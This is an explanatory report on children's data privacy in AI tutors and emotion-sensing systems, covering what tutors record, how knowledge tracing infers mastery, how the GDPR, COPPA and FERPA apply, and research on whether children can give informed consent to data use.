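# Children's data privacy and consent in AI tutoring and emotion-sensing systems

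## What AI tutors record about children, and the laws that apply

An AI tutor is software that chooses exercises, explains material or converses with a pupil, and adapts to what the pupil does. Researchers have built such programs for more than thirty years. Older ones pick the next problem from a bank, while newer ones, such as Khanmigo from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, hold a conversation using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Both kinds have to keep a record of the pupil's work in order to adapt to it. Some products also estimate what a pupil feels from the pupil's face, voice or typing.

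Data protection law sets the terms for collecting and using such records. Three laws often apply to children and schools: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, in the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA).

### How many pupils use AI for schoolwork

Most available figures cover chatbots in general, not tutors built for schools. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and that one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) puts the share using AI for schoolwork at 70%. That survey reached 1,017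 teenagers in April and May 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Pew's figure covers chatbots and Common Sense Media's covers AI, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth. The RAND Corporation's youth panel is a better one. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, drew on it twice in 2025. Between May and December, use of AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% among American middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers, according to K-12 Dive.

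The best source outside the United States is PISA, the test of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs in 91 countries. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, which covers the 2025 round, reports that on average across member countries, 14% of students had never or almost never used an AI chatbot for schoolwork, and about one in five used one almost daily. Frequency of use varied widely between countries, especially among those with above-average science scores. The OECD found less frequent use in Japan and Estonia, two of the high-scoring countries.

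Fewer figures are available for dedicated tutors, and they show lower use. Khanmigo handles about 269,000 interactions on an average weekday, but Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access engage with it.

### One pupil, one session

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl spends twenty minutes adding fractions on an AI tutor that her school has bought. The tutor starts recording when she logs in, noting her account, class, device and the time. The login may involve more than one company. *In the Fine Print* (Barud, Henne and colleagues, 2025) describes an English secondary school where pupils reach a typing app through Microsoft Teams and can sign up for it with a Google account. A pupil who does so has dealt with three providers, each with its own privacy policy, before using the app.

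She then starts on the problems. For each one, a typical tutor stores her answer, whether it was right, how long she took, how many attempts she made and which hints she opened. If the software also captures typing as it happens, it records her pauses and the answers she deleted. The copy of Khan Academy's privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, covers the exercises a user attempts, the videos watched, the skills practised and the time spent on each activity.

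On the fourth problem she gets stuck and opens the chat. Khanmigo takes in the problem on her screen, so she doesn't have to copy it out, and Khan Academy also uses pupils' learning history to improve the tutoring. The chat leaves a transcript. Another clause in the policy, also on ConductAtlas, covers both a user's questions and Khanmigo's replies. Besides questions about fractions, the transcript can include personal remarks. A child may write that she hates maths, or that she slept badly because her parents were arguing. In the Pew survey, 12% of teenagers had turned to chatbots, though not school tutors in particular, for emotional support or advice.

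Some tutors also process speech. The *Privacy Policy* of LearnerX, a small vendor, covers tutoring by voice, in which the system handles the child's voice as well as her words. Video is less common in tutors and better known from related products. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) lists eye and body tracking among the methods American school districts now use to monitor students' behaviour. The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* gives two other examples, software that tracks engagement in class and facial recognition used to monitor exams. A tutor with access to the webcam could collect the same kinds of data.

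Khan Academy's *How is my child's privacy and security protected*, a page for parents whose children have accounts through school, says that school and district administrators can see learning progress, usage and summaries of Khanmigo chats. Parents who link their own account can read the transcripts. The system flags inappropriate or worrying messages and in extreme cases alerts a teacher or administrator. Khan Academy also states that it does not give pupils' names to language model providers or let those providers train models on student data. Other vendors have different arrangements.

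### How a record becomes an estimate

To choose the next exercise, the system uses its log of events to estimate what the girl knows. One of the most widely used methods is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method treats each skill as something a pupil either has or lacks. Nobody can observe which, so the software keeps a probability that the pupil has the skill and revises it after every answer.

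It needs four numbers for each skill. Suppose that for adding fractions they are these:

- a 0.40 chance that the girl already has the skill
- a 0.10 chance that a pupil who has the skill slips and answers wrongly
- a 0.20 chance that a pupil who lacks the skill guesses correctly
- a 0.15 chance that a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it by working through one problem

She answers the first problem correctly. The easiest way to follow the calculation is to imagine a hundred pupils like her. Forty have the skill, and of these 36 answer correctly while 4 slip. Sixty lack it, and of these 12 guess correctly. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from pupils who have the skill, and 36 divided by 48 is 0.75. In the general form that Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out, with L for the chance that the pupil has the skill, S for a slip and G for a guess:

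P(has the skill, given a correct answer) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G] = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The second step allows for learning. There remains a 0.25 chance that she lacked the skill when she answered, and in that case a 0.15 chance that the problem itself taught her. Multiplying the two gives 0.0375. The new estimate is 0.75 + 0.0375 = 0.7875, or about 0.79, and this becomes the starting point for the next problem. (This version leaves out forgetting. Pradhan and colleagues also give one in which a pupil can lose a skill.)

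If she had answered wrongly, the same arithmetic would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.08, and the learning step would then have raised it to about 0.22. A second correct answer after the first would raise the estimate to about 0.95, a level at which tutors of this kind commonly treat a skill as mastered. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes how tutoring systems use the estimate to select the next problem set or skill. In this example, two correct answers would move her on from fractions.

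The estimate depends heavily on numbers that have nothing to do with her. If the chance of a lucky guess were 0.40 instead of 0.20, perhaps because the question is multiple choice, her one correct answer would raise the estimate only to 0.60. Developers usually obtain the slip, guess and learning figures by fitting the model to many pupils' past answers. Pradhan and colleagues point out that several different sets of figures can fit the same answers equally well, and that most existing software produces single best values without showing how uncertain they are. A dashboard may therefore display 0.79 when a range of 0.6 to 0.9 would be more accurate.

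Newer methods replace the four numbers with neural networks, which track many skills at once but are much harder to interpret. A conversational tutor doesn't have to use knowledge tracing at all. In each case, though, the system uses events to infer something about a child that the child never stated.

### Supplied, observed and inferred data

The session's records fall into three groups, according to where they came from. The girl supplied her answers, her chat messages and what she said aloud. The system observed others as she worked, such as the response times, the hints, the deleted attempts and the device she used, and she may not have known she was producing them. The 0.79 is an inference, as is any score for boredom or frustration that the product computes.

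An inference can also be wrong even when every record behind it is correct. The log entry "answered in 41 seconds" is accurate if the clock was working, but a tutor that infers from such entries that a child "has probably mastered fractions" may still be mistaken.

A few items fit more than one category. In a voice recording, the pupil supplies the words, but the system can also observe her pitch and hesitation and draw conclusions from them. A chat summary consists largely of what the pupil wrote, but she did not choose what went into it.

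### The GDPR, COPPA and FERPA

The GDPR protects people of any age. It covers personal data, which is information relating to a person who is or can be identified. A pupil's name is personal data, and so is an estimate attached to her account. The GDPR binds companies, public bodies and other organisations that handle such data in the EU, and many outside the EU that offer services to people there. The United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the GDPR's principles. Organisations must handle data lawfully, fairly and openly, collect only what they need for specific purposes, keep it accurate and secure, delete it when they no longer need it, and be able to show that they comply. People have the right to see their data, to correct it and, in some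 circumstances, to have it erased. Children merit specific protection under the GDPR. Its article on children's consent applies only where an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent.

In the United States, COPPA protects children under 13. It applies to operators of commercial websites, apps and other online services that are directed at children or that knowingly collect personal information from them. Addae and colleagues note that personal information includes photographs, audio, video and identifiers that can be used to recognise a device over time. Before collecting any of this, an operator must, with some exceptions, give notice of what it does with the information and obtain verifiable parental consent, which means using a method designed to show that the person consenting is the parent. Parents can review the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection.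 The operator must also keep the data secure and collect only what the activity reasonably requires. COPPA does not apply to public schools or, in general, to nonprofits, but it does apply to the for-profit vendors that schools use. Khan Academy is a nonprofit and would seem to be exempt, but ConductAtlas lists COPPA among the laws relevant to Khan Academy's data about children under 13.

FERPA, which dates from 1974, is the oldest of the three laws. It protects pupils' education records at schools and agencies that receive federal funds, and it places duties on those institutions, not directly on their vendors. Parents may inspect the records and ask for corrections, and these rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. A school generally needs written consent to disclose identifiable information from the records, but the exceptions are broad. Hurkadli and Stewart list school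 officials with a "legitimate educational interest", audits, health and safety emergencies, and court orders. An education record must relate directly to a student and be maintained by the school or someone acting for it, so a vendor's logs can qualify. Hurkadli and Stewart note that some of the metadata that platforms collect may not qualify, and that FERPA governs how records are used and shared but not how they are collected.

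Which law applies depends on the child's age, where she lives, and whether she uses the software through school or on her own. If a girl under 13 attends an American public school and a for-profit company makes the tutor, COPPA applies to the company and FERPA applies to the school. COPPA stops applying when she turns 13. If at 14 she uses a chatbot at home for her homework, neither federal statute covers the conversation, though state law might. California passed a student privacy law more than ten years ago, and at least 20 other states have followed. In France or England, the GDPR or its British counterpart would apply in all of these cases.

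### When a school buys a tutor

The GDPR divides responsibility by role. Suppose a state secondary school in England buys the fractions tutor. The school is the controller, the body that decides why personal data is used (here, to teach maths) and how (through the tutor). The company stores the answers and computes the estimates on the school's instructions, so it is a processor. A contract between them must set out those instructions, and the school carries the main responsibility to pupils and parents.

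An organization's role as controller or processor depends on what it does with the data, whatever its contract calls it. If the company begins to study the chat transcripts to develop a new product, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. In practice, it is often hard to tell which role a company is playing. Barud and colleagues report that edtech providers, which sell software or devices to schools, often regard themselves as processors only, which leaves the liability with the school. A school may have many such relationships to sort out. In the United States, districts used an average of 2,982 different edtech tools in the 2024–25 school year, and individual students used an average of 48, according to figures that Hurkadli and Stewart cite.

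A controller also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. These are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The English school would normally rely on its public task of providing education, so it would not need consent from the girl or her parents to record her answers. For certain kinds of data, such as health data, the school must also satisfy a further condition. Whether this rule covers a face or a voice depends on what the system does with it. The company works under the school's legal basis while it acts as processor, but it would need its own legal basis for its new product.

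## The adult that general data protection law has in mind

The girl in the fractions lesson has all the rights that the GDPR gives an adult, and a few that it gives only to children. Even so, there is a case that the law protects her less well than it would protect an adult in her place. It has five premises:

1. General data protection law leans on a person who understands what an organisation wants to do with their data and is free to refuse.
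2. Children often lack the capacity to understand and weigh such a request.
3. Parents and schools decide for children, but their decisions do not fully make up for this.
4. Data about emotions escapes some of the categories that the law protects more strictly.
5. The effects of data use last longer for a child.

The conclusion is that protection designed for adults leaves children with less.

The argument depends mostly on the first three premises. If the law works through an informed person who can refuse, and neither the child nor anyone acting for her fills that role well, then she lacks a safeguard that adults have. The premise about emotions applies to adults too, because a boredom score is the same kind of data whether the bored person is 12 or 40. It matters here because data without extra protection has only the ordinary protection, which relies on that informed person. The premise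 about duration matters because a failure does more harm if its effects last longer.

### What valid consent requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) opens with recitals, which explain its binding articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 7 says that people "should have control of their own personal data". Consent is the most direct form of that control. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the person consented. If a request for consent is part of a written document that also covers other matters, it must be set apart from them and written in plain language. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

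Suppose the fractions tutor gains a feature that estimates boredom from the webcam, and the school asks the girl whether she agrees to it. To give informed consent, she must know at least who the controller is and what the data is for. Her consent must also be specific, so if the company wants the recordings for product research too, she should be able to accept one use and refuse the other. She must actively show that she agrees, since silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

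The hardest condition to meet is that consent must be freely given. Under Recital 42, consent isn't free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". A pupil who has to sit apart with a worksheet, or explain her refusal in front of the class, suffers a detriment. Recital 43 rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly where the controller is a public authority, such as an English state school.

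The girl's "yes" would therefore probably be invalid. This gives her some protection, because the school can't use a ticked box to justify the webcam. But if the webcam is necessary for the school's public task, the school could rely on that task instead and wouldn't have to ask her.

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases, but other parts of the regulation also require an active and competent person. Another basis is a contract with the person, and the Council of Europe notes that children generally cannot enter into contracts. Data rights also depend on someone using them. If the tutor wrongly records that the girl failed a test, she can ask to see the record and have it corrected, free of charge, and the controller normally has a month to reply. But she first has to know that the record exists, suspect that it is wrong and work out whom to ask. Where the school relies on its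 public task, she can object to the use of her data, but she has to give grounds that relate to her own situation. A parent can do these things for her, but only if the parent knows about the record or how her data is being used.

Some duties, such as keeping data secure, apply even if nobody asks, and a regulator can investigate without a complaint. So the first premise is true in a moderate form. The law relies on an informed person who is free to refuse, but not on that person alone.

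Recital 38 gives the best clue to the adult the law has in mind. It says children "merit specific protection" because they "may be less aware of the risks, consequences and safeguards concerned" and of their rights. The implied comparison can only be with an adult who is more aware. The recital applies this protection in particular to marketing, to personality or user profiles, and to data collected through services offered directly to a child. A running estimate of a pupil's knowledge or boredom looks a lot like a user profile, although a recital creates no duty by itself.

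Malgieri and Niklas (2020), in *Vulnerable data subjects*, observe that writing on data protection has generally treated the "data subject", the person the data is about, as a single and rigid notion, and that nobody has made clear whether it means an average person. They also quote guidance from the EU's data protection regulators that children can be considered "not able to knowingly and thoughtfully oppose or consent" to the use of their data. This claim is much stronger than the one in Recital 38, and it is hard to reconcile with Recital 65, which provides for people who consented as children and later want their data removed.

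### Consent often fails adults too

A serious objection to the whole argument is that few adults resemble this informed person either. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2013, the American law professor Solove (2012) coined the term "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach. The law gives people rights to notice, access and consent, and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. Solove argues that this approach cannot give them meaningful control.

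Part of the trouble is how people decide. Solove writes that most people don't read privacy notices, and those who do often fail to understand them. Few of those who understand a notice know enough to judge the consequences, and the way a choice is presented may lead even those few to choose badly. In one survey he cites, 75% of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other sites or companies.

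A perfectly rational reader would still face what Solove calls structural problems. One is scale, since too many organisations hold data about each person for anyone to deal with them one by one. Another is aggregation. Someone reveals one harmless fact and later a second, and a company combines the two to infer a third that she would never have revealed. In an AI tutor, slow answers on Mondays and log-ins after midnight might each mean little but together suggest trouble at home. A person can't weigh that risk when she consents, because nobody has made the inference yet. People also tend to prefer a benefit now to avoiding a harm later, and privacy harms often build up slowly.

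The GDPR's stricter conditions don't solve this. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, calls its approach far superior to the common American one, in which a company posts a notice and treats silence as agreement. But a person who clicks "accept" may understand no more than one who does nothing. He cites a study in which a compulsory "I agree" box raised readership of the terms by only 1%, and adds that even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. He concludes that most privacy consent is a fiction. He would keep consent, but only as a weak licence, and the organisation would have to be loyal to the person and avoid unreasonable risk.

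This doesn't affect the first premise, since Solove's complaint is that the law relies too heavily on people's choices. But it undermines the conclusion, which compares children with adults. If consent gives adults nothing, it can't give children less, and the supposed problem with childhood is a problem with the law in general.

Solove (2013) still opposes giving up self-management, partly because some people do use it, for instance by carefully adjusting their social media settings. Adults can also delete a maths app they dislike, whereas a child has to open hers when the teacher tells the class to. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that privacy notices are valuable even if consent frameworks aren't, and Solove points out that writing a notice forces a company to examine its own practices. Children benefit from this even if they never read the notice.

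The objection also strengthens another premise. A parent who consents for a child is one of the adults Solove describes, and she has the child's notices to read as well as her own. Hurkadli and Stewart give a figure of 48 edtech tools per American student, so the child's notices could number in the dozens.

### Whether children differ in kind

Defenders of the argument can reply that the failings of adult consent are irrelevant because children differ from adults in kind. They can point to children's dependence, compulsory schooling and unfinished development. A feature should count as a difference in kind only if ordinary adults don't share it at all.

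Dependence comes closest to separating children from adults. An adult who clicks "I agree" without reading takes the risk herself, but when a parent does so for a child, the child bears the result. The child then relies on the parent to choose well, and parents and schools may have reasons of their own, such as wanting to see everything a child types or wanting free software. Few adults are in this position, apart from those with a legal guardian. But dependence fades with age, and a 17-year-old who runs her own accounts is closer to an adult than to a seven-year-old.

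The argument from compulsory schooling is weaker, because adults also face requests they can't realistically refuse. The regulators' guidance that Malgieri and Niklas discuss lists employees, patients and asylum seekers alongside children as people who may struggle to consent or object. The constraint is more severe for a child, who can't lawfully leave school the way an employee can resign, but many adults face the same kind of constraint. Compulsory schooling also accounts for only part of a child's use of AI, since no law requires her to ask a chatbot for help at home.

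Unfinished development covers two claims. The first is that children judge risks less well than adults do. Solove remarks that many social media users are teenagers, whose capacity for making decisions isn't fully mature. The difference is one of degree and doesn't hold in every case, since a careful 15-year-old may understand a privacy notice better than her father does.

The other claim is that using a child's data can affect who she becomes. In *An international perspective on data protection for children's education data*, Milkaite, a researcher in law and technology at Ghent University, quotes a warning from the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy that profiling limits children's "potential self-development" because predictions and nudges can determine their options in advance. If this effect exists, it could be a real difference between children and adults, because adults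 have less development ahead of them. Since nobody can yet foresee the long-term impact, as Milkaite acknowledges, the claim is for now a reason for caution.

The claim of a difference in kind holds fairly well for young children who depend on others' decisions, but poorly in other cases. Malgieri and Niklas offer a better account, taken from the bioethicist Florencia Luna. Everyone is vulnerable to some extent, but some people have more "layers" of vulnerability than others, and the layers change with time and place. In class, the girl is young, has to be there and depends on a teacher who marks her work. At home, she can close a chatbot when she likes, but no school has checked it. A disability or her family's poverty could add further layers, and some layers make others worse.

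This account is less clear-cut than an age limit, but it is enough for the argument, because a large difference of degree can support a comparison such as "less protection". Malgieri and Niklas also distinguish two kinds of vulnerability. A person may be in a poor position to make decisions about her data, or more exposed to harm from its use, and children are vulnerable in both ways.

### The rules the GDPR already has for children

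A different objection is that the GDPR doesn't treat children as small adults. Several of its provisions deal with them specifically:

- Article 8 requires a parent's consent for some online services, below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16.
- Under Article 12 and Recital 58, information addressed to a child must be in language that the child can easily understand.
- Under Article 6, a controller that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against the person's own, particularly if that person is a child.
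- Under Recital 65, people who consented as children should be able to have the data erased later, even as adults.
- Under Recital 71, fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects should not concern a child.
- Recital 75 names children as vulnerable people whose data can carry particular risks, which bears on whether a controller must carry out a formal impact assessment.

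Parental consent, plain language and later erasure are mostly repairs to the consent model, and each still depends on someone reading a notice, making a decision or asking for deletion. The rules on legitimate interests, automated decisions and risk do more for a child who does nothing, but they have gaps. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their own tasks, so the balancing test in that rule doesn't protect a pupil when a state school uses her data to teach her. Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions, doesn't mention children, although its recital does. It also probably wouldn't cover an AI tutor's choice of the next exercise, though it might cover a program that assigned pupils to sets without a teacher's involvement.

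Lawyers can read more protection into these provisions than their wording suggests. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Malgieri's 2023 book argues that the GDPR seems geared to an "average" person but leaves room for a reading that protects vulnerable ones. Milkaite puts more of the blame on weak enforcement of the existing rules. Regulators see a need for clarification. In January 2026, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the board of EU data protection authorities announced that it would issue guidelines on how the law applies to children's data, according to CADE's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data* (2026).

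The objection is correct that the GDPR has special rules for children. The argument can hold only if it is narrowed to the claim that these rules reduce the gap between children and adults but don't close it.

### What the remaining premises need

The premise about capacity needs evidence that children understand data requests less well than adults do, even when the explanation is clear and suited to their age. If such an explanation closes the gap, the problem is bad notices, not children's capacity. The evidence also has to cover inferred data, because a child may know that the tutoring system stores her answers without realising that it infers other things about her from them. It should also indicate roughly the age at which children stop having this difficulty.

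Examples of parents and schools making careless choices for children prove little, since adults also choose carelessly for themselves. The evidence has to show that children end up less protected when parents or schools decide for them than adults do when they decide for themselves. The premise would be weakened if parents were stricter with their children's data than with their own, or if schools negotiated terms no individual could get.

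Whether emotion data falls outside the more strictly protected categories is largely a legal question, and the answer may depend on the signal and how the system uses it. The premise holds only if realistic systems produce output outside those categories and the protection that remains is weaker in practice.

A 12-year-old has more years ahead of her than a 40-year-old, so records about her could affect her for longer. To show that they do, we would need evidence that schools or vendors keep the records for years, or that conclusions drawn from them reach people who later make decisions about her. If the school deletes her boredom scores at the end of term and nobody has acted on them, the claim of lasting effects fails for those scores.

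## Whether a child can give informed consent

Most research on children's consent comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had to decide how much say a child should have in an operation or a drug trial. Medical ethics also supplies the usual definition of capacity, which has four parts:

- understanding what someone proposes to do
- appreciating what it would mean for oneself
- reasoning about the benefits, risks and alternatives
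- expressing a choice

Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. A girl in hospital may understand and be able to repeat that a drug causes tiredness, without appreciating that she might be too tired for Saturday's football match.

Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, trace the skills behind each part. Children have enough language to express a choice from about age 5. Attention matures at around 7 to 10, and recall is close to adult levels by 10 to 12. Reasoning improves a lot between 8 and 11. Appreciation is the strictest standard because it requires abstract thinking about things that haven't happened yet. Since these skills develop at different speeds, a child can hold a firm opinion about a proposal she only partly understands.

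Besides capacity, valid consent requires that the person be well informed and decide voluntarily, according to Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) in *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*. A pupil could pass a test of all four parts of capacity and still have no real option to refuse. In *Children's data and privacy online*, Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri quote a Scottish schoolboy who complained that often "you can't get any further without giving your information".

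A 17-year-old may have the full capacity of an adult but lack the legal power to consent. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP, 1995) holds that only a patient with both can give informed consent. For other children, a parent gives permission and, where appropriate, the child gives assent, which is the child's own agreement and has less legal force than consent.

### Experiments on children's capacity

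*The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 answered questions about hypothetical medical problems, such as what happens if a person who takes insulin misses an injection. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less about the treatments and reasoned less well about them, but their choices were as reasonable as those of the older participants. Because a child can make a sensible choice without following the explanation, the choice alone is poor evidence of capacity.

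Three decades later, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, studied real decisions. Their subjects were 161 Dutch hospital patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for an actual medical study. An interviewer explained that study to each child in simple language and asked questions covering the four parts, which took 15 to 20 minutes. Experts also judged each child's capacity so that the researchers could check the interview results against their judgments. Based on the interview, 61 children were classed as lacking capacity, compared with 54 based on the experts' judgments. The two methods agreed fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

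Capacity to consent was unlikely below the age of 9.6, probable above 11.2, and varied from child to child in between. In the same group, Hein and colleagues found that age explained about 56% of the variation in capacity and intelligence about 13%. Experience of illness made almost no difference. After they adjusted for age and intelligence, the risk or complexity of the medical study also made almost no difference, perhaps because a clear explanation can make up for complexity.

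Younger children can follow more than these cutoffs suggest. *Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) reviews several experiments with them. In one, Burke and colleagues gave 251 children explanations suited to their age and compared them with 237 adults. Among children aged 6 to 9, 73% understood the purpose of a medical study and 64% could describe its risks, although only 24% could define the word "research", against 72% of adults. Abramovitch and colleagues found less understanding among 21 children aged 5 and 6. Most could say what would happen to them in a study, but only 10% understood its purpose. In a pilot with 18 healthy children and teenagers, Ondrusek and colleagues found that those under 9 understood most aspects of a study poorly or not at all.

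These researchers asked different questions and set different pass marks, which helps explain why they disagree about the youngest children. Some psychologists and ethicists also doubt that capacity starts at around 12. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children* traces the belief that it does to the Swiss psychologist Piaget, whose methods relied on children explaining their thoughts in words. Later researchers improved on his methods and found some of the same abilities in much younger children.

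### Calm decisions and heated ones

The children in the Dutch study had time, a patient interviewer and no audience. Psychologists call thinking in such conditions "cold", and thinking while excited, upset or under pressure "hot". *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The ability to think logically reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations did not until after 18.

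The age of 16 does not contradict the Dutch figure of 11.2, because the two studies measured different things. Hein and colleagues asked whether a child was good enough at making one well-explained decision, while Icenogle and colleagues asked when people stop improving. An 11-year-old can make such a decision well enough and still have years of development left.

Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues illustrate the difference with the story of Elsa, a girl with diabetes. At 10 she could adjust her own insulin pump with only general supervision from her parents. At 12 she started secondary school, hid her illness from her friends and often took the pump off. She still knew how diabetes works, but she now had to act on that knowledge in a different setting.

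Other teenagers can be part of that setting. *Peers increase adolescent risk taking (2011)* describes an experiment in which adolescents and adults played a driving game inside a brain scanner, first alone and then while peers watched from the next room. Only the adolescents showed more activity in the brain's reward regions when peers were watching, and this activity predicted how many risks they took. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* reports, however, that young drivers take more risks only when they think their passengers expect it. According to *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, the effect of peers disappears when the player's mother or an unfamiliar adult is present.

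A teacher in the room might therefore protect a pupil from showing off, but adults exert pressure too. Grisso (2003) compared 927 adolescents with 466 young adults on decisions criminal defendants face, such as whether to accept a plea deal. Those aged 15 and under performed worse than the adults, and adolescents more often made choices that reflected compliance with authority. Switching on a webcam is much less serious than accepting a plea deal, but that request may also come from an adult the pupil is used to obeying.

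### Whether the medical findings carry over to data

Capacity is specific to a decision, as *The ethics of psychopharmacological research in legal minors* points out, so a child may be able to make one kind of choice but not another. The ages at which children gain capacity seem fairly stable, at least across medical decisions. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot study on genetic testing, found that capacity was unlikely up to age 10.0 and very likely from age 11.8, close to the figures for drug trials.

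Data use is in some ways harder for a child to understand than medical care. A blood test is concrete and soon over, whereas a boredom score is invisible, and someone may use it long afterwards for a purpose that nobody mentioned. Waligora and colleagues report that Susman and colleagues studied 44 patients aged 7 to 20 and found that concrete information was easier to grasp than abstract information, and that the older patients understood abstract concepts no better than the children did. Children in the Dutch study had an interviewer to talk to, while an app usually offers a privacy notice and a button. The four parts of capacity apply to data as well as to medicine, but the ages at which children reach them may differ.

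Several studies have directly examined what children know about data. Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri (2020), in *Digital by Default*, held 28 focus groups with 169 pupils aged 11 to 16 at six schools in England, Wales and Scotland. The sessions used games and real-life scenarios, starting with familiar topics and working up to profiling. The pupils spoke confidently about privacy between people, and described using fake details, removing tags from photos and switching accounts to control who saw what. They rarely thought of data held by schools, doctors or governments, and were rather bewildered when the researchers brought it up.

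Even the youngest pupils could list things their school knew about them, such as attendance, photographs and, in some schools, the fingerprints they used to pay for lunch. Most were not concerned. "They're my school, they're going to keep my data safe," said a boy of 11 or 12. Pupils assumed learning apps kept data inside the school and wouldn't share it without their permission. When the researchers pressed them, the pupils realised they didn't know whether this was true.

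Stoilova and colleagues think children learn about privacy from friends and family and then apply the same ideas to institutions and companies. Among friends, the information that matters is mostly what a person chooses to tell. An AI tutor also observes pupils and infers things about them, so a child who is careful about what she types may wrongly believe she has controlled everything the company knows about her.

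The same three researchers reviewed the earlier literature in *Children's data and privacy online* (London School of Economics, 2019) and concluded that children understand commercial uses of data least well, and that even the oldest struggle with the full complexity of data flows. *How Should We Support Designing Privacy-Friendly Apps for Children* (2023) describes similar difficulties in understanding how other companies collect data and what they might later do with it.

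Children struggle to give informed consent partly because companies explain their data practices poorly. In the laboratory study *Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks (2018)*, children found it hard to work out how apps used information and where it went. The researchers then showed them a map of the companies and countries their favourite apps might be sending data to. Children aged 8 to 10 understood the map and discussed it. The clearer explanation helped them understand more, though it is easier to see that data goes to another country than to judge the possible consequences.

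Explanations at home may help too. In *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps*, Chen, Gumusel and colleagues (2026) gave nine American children aged 8 to 12 a mock social media app full of manipulative design. One screen hid the option to refuse location sharing, and another made the child's profile public by default. Some children noticed the tricks. Children whose parents had explained how apps ask for and use data often reasoned about the screens, while those who had mainly learned rules about what to avoid tended to miss the preselected settings, though there were exceptions. The study covered only nine families, most of them headed by professionals or academics, so this is only a hint about what works.

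Conversational systems add a difficulty that explaining them to a child may not remove. Addae and colleagues warn that a friendly chatbot can encourage children to reveal too much. In design sessions described in *Toys that listen, talk, and play (2026)*, children aged 6 to 11 treated AI toys as social actors, although they also challenged toys that behaved inconsistently. Teenagers better understand what these systems are, but they may still become attached to them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, which are built for friendship or romance. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. A maths tutor is unlikely to cause grief, but a pupil who knows that it is a program could still confide in it as she would in a friend.

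None of these privacy studies used a structured test of all four parts for a single data request, and most had no adults for comparison. That comparison matters because, as Solove points out, adults often misunderstand privacy policies too. The case that children have less capacity than adults is therefore strong for those under about 10, for whom the medical and privacy evidence agree, but weak for 15-year-olds, whose parents may misunderstand inferred data just as badly as they do.

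### Two pupils and a webcam

Suppose a school wants its AI tutor to detect boredom through the webcam, and a teacher asks a nine-year-old boy and a fifteen-year-old girl for their consent. She tells each of them separately, "The camera will film your face while you work. A program will guess from the video how bored you are and give you a score. If the score is high, the tutor will change the exercise. I will be able to see the scores, and the company will keep them until the summer. If you say no, you can use the tutor without the camera."

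The teacher checks understanding by asking each pupil to explain the plan back to her. The boy can probably say that the camera will film him and that he'll get different sums if he is bored. He will probably have more trouble with the word "guess", and may think the program measures boredom the way a thermometer measures temperature. The girl can explain that the score is an estimate and might be wrong. But if the teacher had mentioned only the camera, the girl might have thought about the video without considering the score.

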